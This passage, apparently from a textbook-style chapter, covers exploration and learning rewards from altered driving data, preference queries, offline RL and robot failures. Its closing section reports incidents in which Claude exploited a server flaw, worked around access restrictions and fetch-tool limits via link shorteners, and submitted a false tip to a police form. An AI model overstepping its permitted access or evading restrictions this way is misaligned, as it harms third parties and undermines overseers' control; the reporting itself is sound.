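Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples of driving but no real collisions, so they created some artificially. They took recorded trips, shifted the car partway through, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. In some of the altered trips, the car leaves the road or hits another vehicle. They trained the driving model on both the real and altered trips, with additional penalties for undesirable events and a term that encouraged progress. Removing individual parts of the method in simulation showed that each one mattered. The full model could also drive a real car.

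Altering recorded drives, for example by shifting a van half a meter on the road, is cheap and doesn't require anyone to drive dangerously. The altered data mostly covers situations close to the recorded ones, where a slightly inaccurate copy of an expert is likely to end up. A shift that small wouldn't produce an example of driving through a garden.

The altered trips also contain no new evidence about what people want. Bansal and colleagues could penalize collisions because engineers already know that collisions are bad and can write a rule that detects them. For a harm that nobody has thought of, people would still have to judge the altered trips.

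### Choosing what to ask or try

The number of possible questions is enormous, so learners usually ask about cases on which their candidate rewards disagree. The earlier example of transfer to new towns had three candidates: the true reward, one that penalized the garden turn instead of the flowers, and one whose penalty for the flowers was too small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they predict these chances that a customer chooses the first option:

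| Question | True reward | Penalty on the turn | Penalty too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road or alley? | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Alley or garden? | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.48 |
| Paved path or road? | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.73 |

A handful of answers to each of the last two questions would separate the candidates, but no number of answers to the first would. All three questions can use simulated trips. A company that already has varied logs can choose pairs of recorded trips in the same way, which is also harmless, but the pairs can't include the bridge if no recorded trip crosses it.

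Choosing what a robot should try is harder. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a learner that doesn't know where actions lead or what the expert would do. The learner keeps the rewards that fit its observations so far, then explores where more data would narrow them down most. Guarantees for this kind of exploration limit how many trials the learner needs, but they don't account for the harm each trial does, so a drive through the flower beds counts the same as a drive down the alley.

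Exploration methods often rely on optimism, which means trying the option with the highest upper bound on its reward. At the depot gate, an optimistic robot with no information about the unrecorded routes is as likely to try the garden as the bridge. But if customers' comparisons have already lowered the garden's upper bound, the robot tries the bridge. Asking customers first therefore makes optimism much safer, provided that they saw an accurate simulation.

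*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) applies optimism to language models. It adds one term to the DPO loss from the previous section:

$$\min_\pi\ \ \alpha\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big] + L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi).$$

The new term, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already tends to write, and so raises the probability of unfamiliar ones. People then compare the new responses, and training continues on their comparisons.

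The proof that the method uses comparisons efficiently covers only settings where the same action always has the same result. This assumption is reasonable for writing a reply, since adding a word to a given text always produces the same longer text. It doesn't hold for a robot in traffic or a language model that sends messages to strangers.

### How much exploratory data helps

The best evidence that exploration is worthwhile comes from simulations, where it harms no one. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let agents explore without any reward, then labeled the resulting data with the reward for a particular task and trained a policy on it offline. With these data, ordinary algorithms with no special protection against missing data matched or outperformed the best offline methods.

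This approach fits the coverage theorems because exploratory data contain the records that correct an ordinary learner's overestimates. It also separates learning what happens from learning what people want, as Rahtz and colleagues did, so the same exploratory data can be used with many rewards.

However, the rewards in this experiment were correct. The earlier experiments with zero, random and negated rewards suggest that broad data can make things worse when the reward labels are bad. A company that spends its whole budget on exploration and leaves none for judging the results could end up with a worse robot than if it had trained the robot to copy its drivers.

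Exploratory data can be useful without including disasters. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares offline reinforcement learning with behavioral cloning, which copies recorded actions. It shows that offline learning from sufficiently noisy data can beat copying an expert, especially in long tasks. In the experiments, which included robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, the advantage was clearest when rewards were rare or the data were noisy.

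A likely reason is that a copied policy has many chances during a long task to drift into a situation the expert never encountered, whereas noisy data include mistakes and what follows them. On a delivery trip, most of these mistakes are harmless, such as missing a turn or choosing a slow lane, so the company could collect many of them without doing much harm. They would help the robot recover from its own errors, but it wouldn't learn from them how bad it is to crush the flowers, and the offline learner would still need a reward for each recorded step.

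### Learning from real failures

Robots fail many times once they start working. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes RECAP, a method for using these failures in training. RECAP trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, on a mixture of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people.

A separate value function estimates how well an attempt is going, and RECAP uses it to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The model learns to predict actions given this mark. When the robot is in use, engineers set the mark to "better". Failed attempts can therefore stay in the training data without becoming examples to copy, much as labeled pretraining keeps harmful text without encouraging a model to write it. If the value function is accurate enough, a good action within a failed attempt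 is still marked "better".

Engineers can exaggerate the mark's influence to get even better actions, but *π\*0.6* warns that doing so strongly can push a robot's actions to the extremes of their support and make its behavior aggressive. This is another form of the problem with optimizing a learned score too hard.

All of this depends on failures doing little harm. A robot that drops a shirt while folding laundry can pick it up again, but in a live setting, an attempt can affect people who never agreed to take part.

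*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes several unintended actions by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

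Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes a July 18 incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the final step.

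These cases came from evaluations and internal use, but a system that gathered training data in the same way would run the same risk. Choosing pages at random gives broad coverage, but it also led the model to a page where a made-up answer could waste detectives' time. A person watching could have blocked the submission, since a form does nothing until someone sends it. The link-shortening cases are more like Road Runner, because the model found a route that the restriction didn't cover.

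Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Models can explore offline copies of websites more safely, but these copies don't include the people who would normally react. A copy of the police page could record that a model had sent a false tip, but someone would still have to label that as wrong because no detective would be there to complain.
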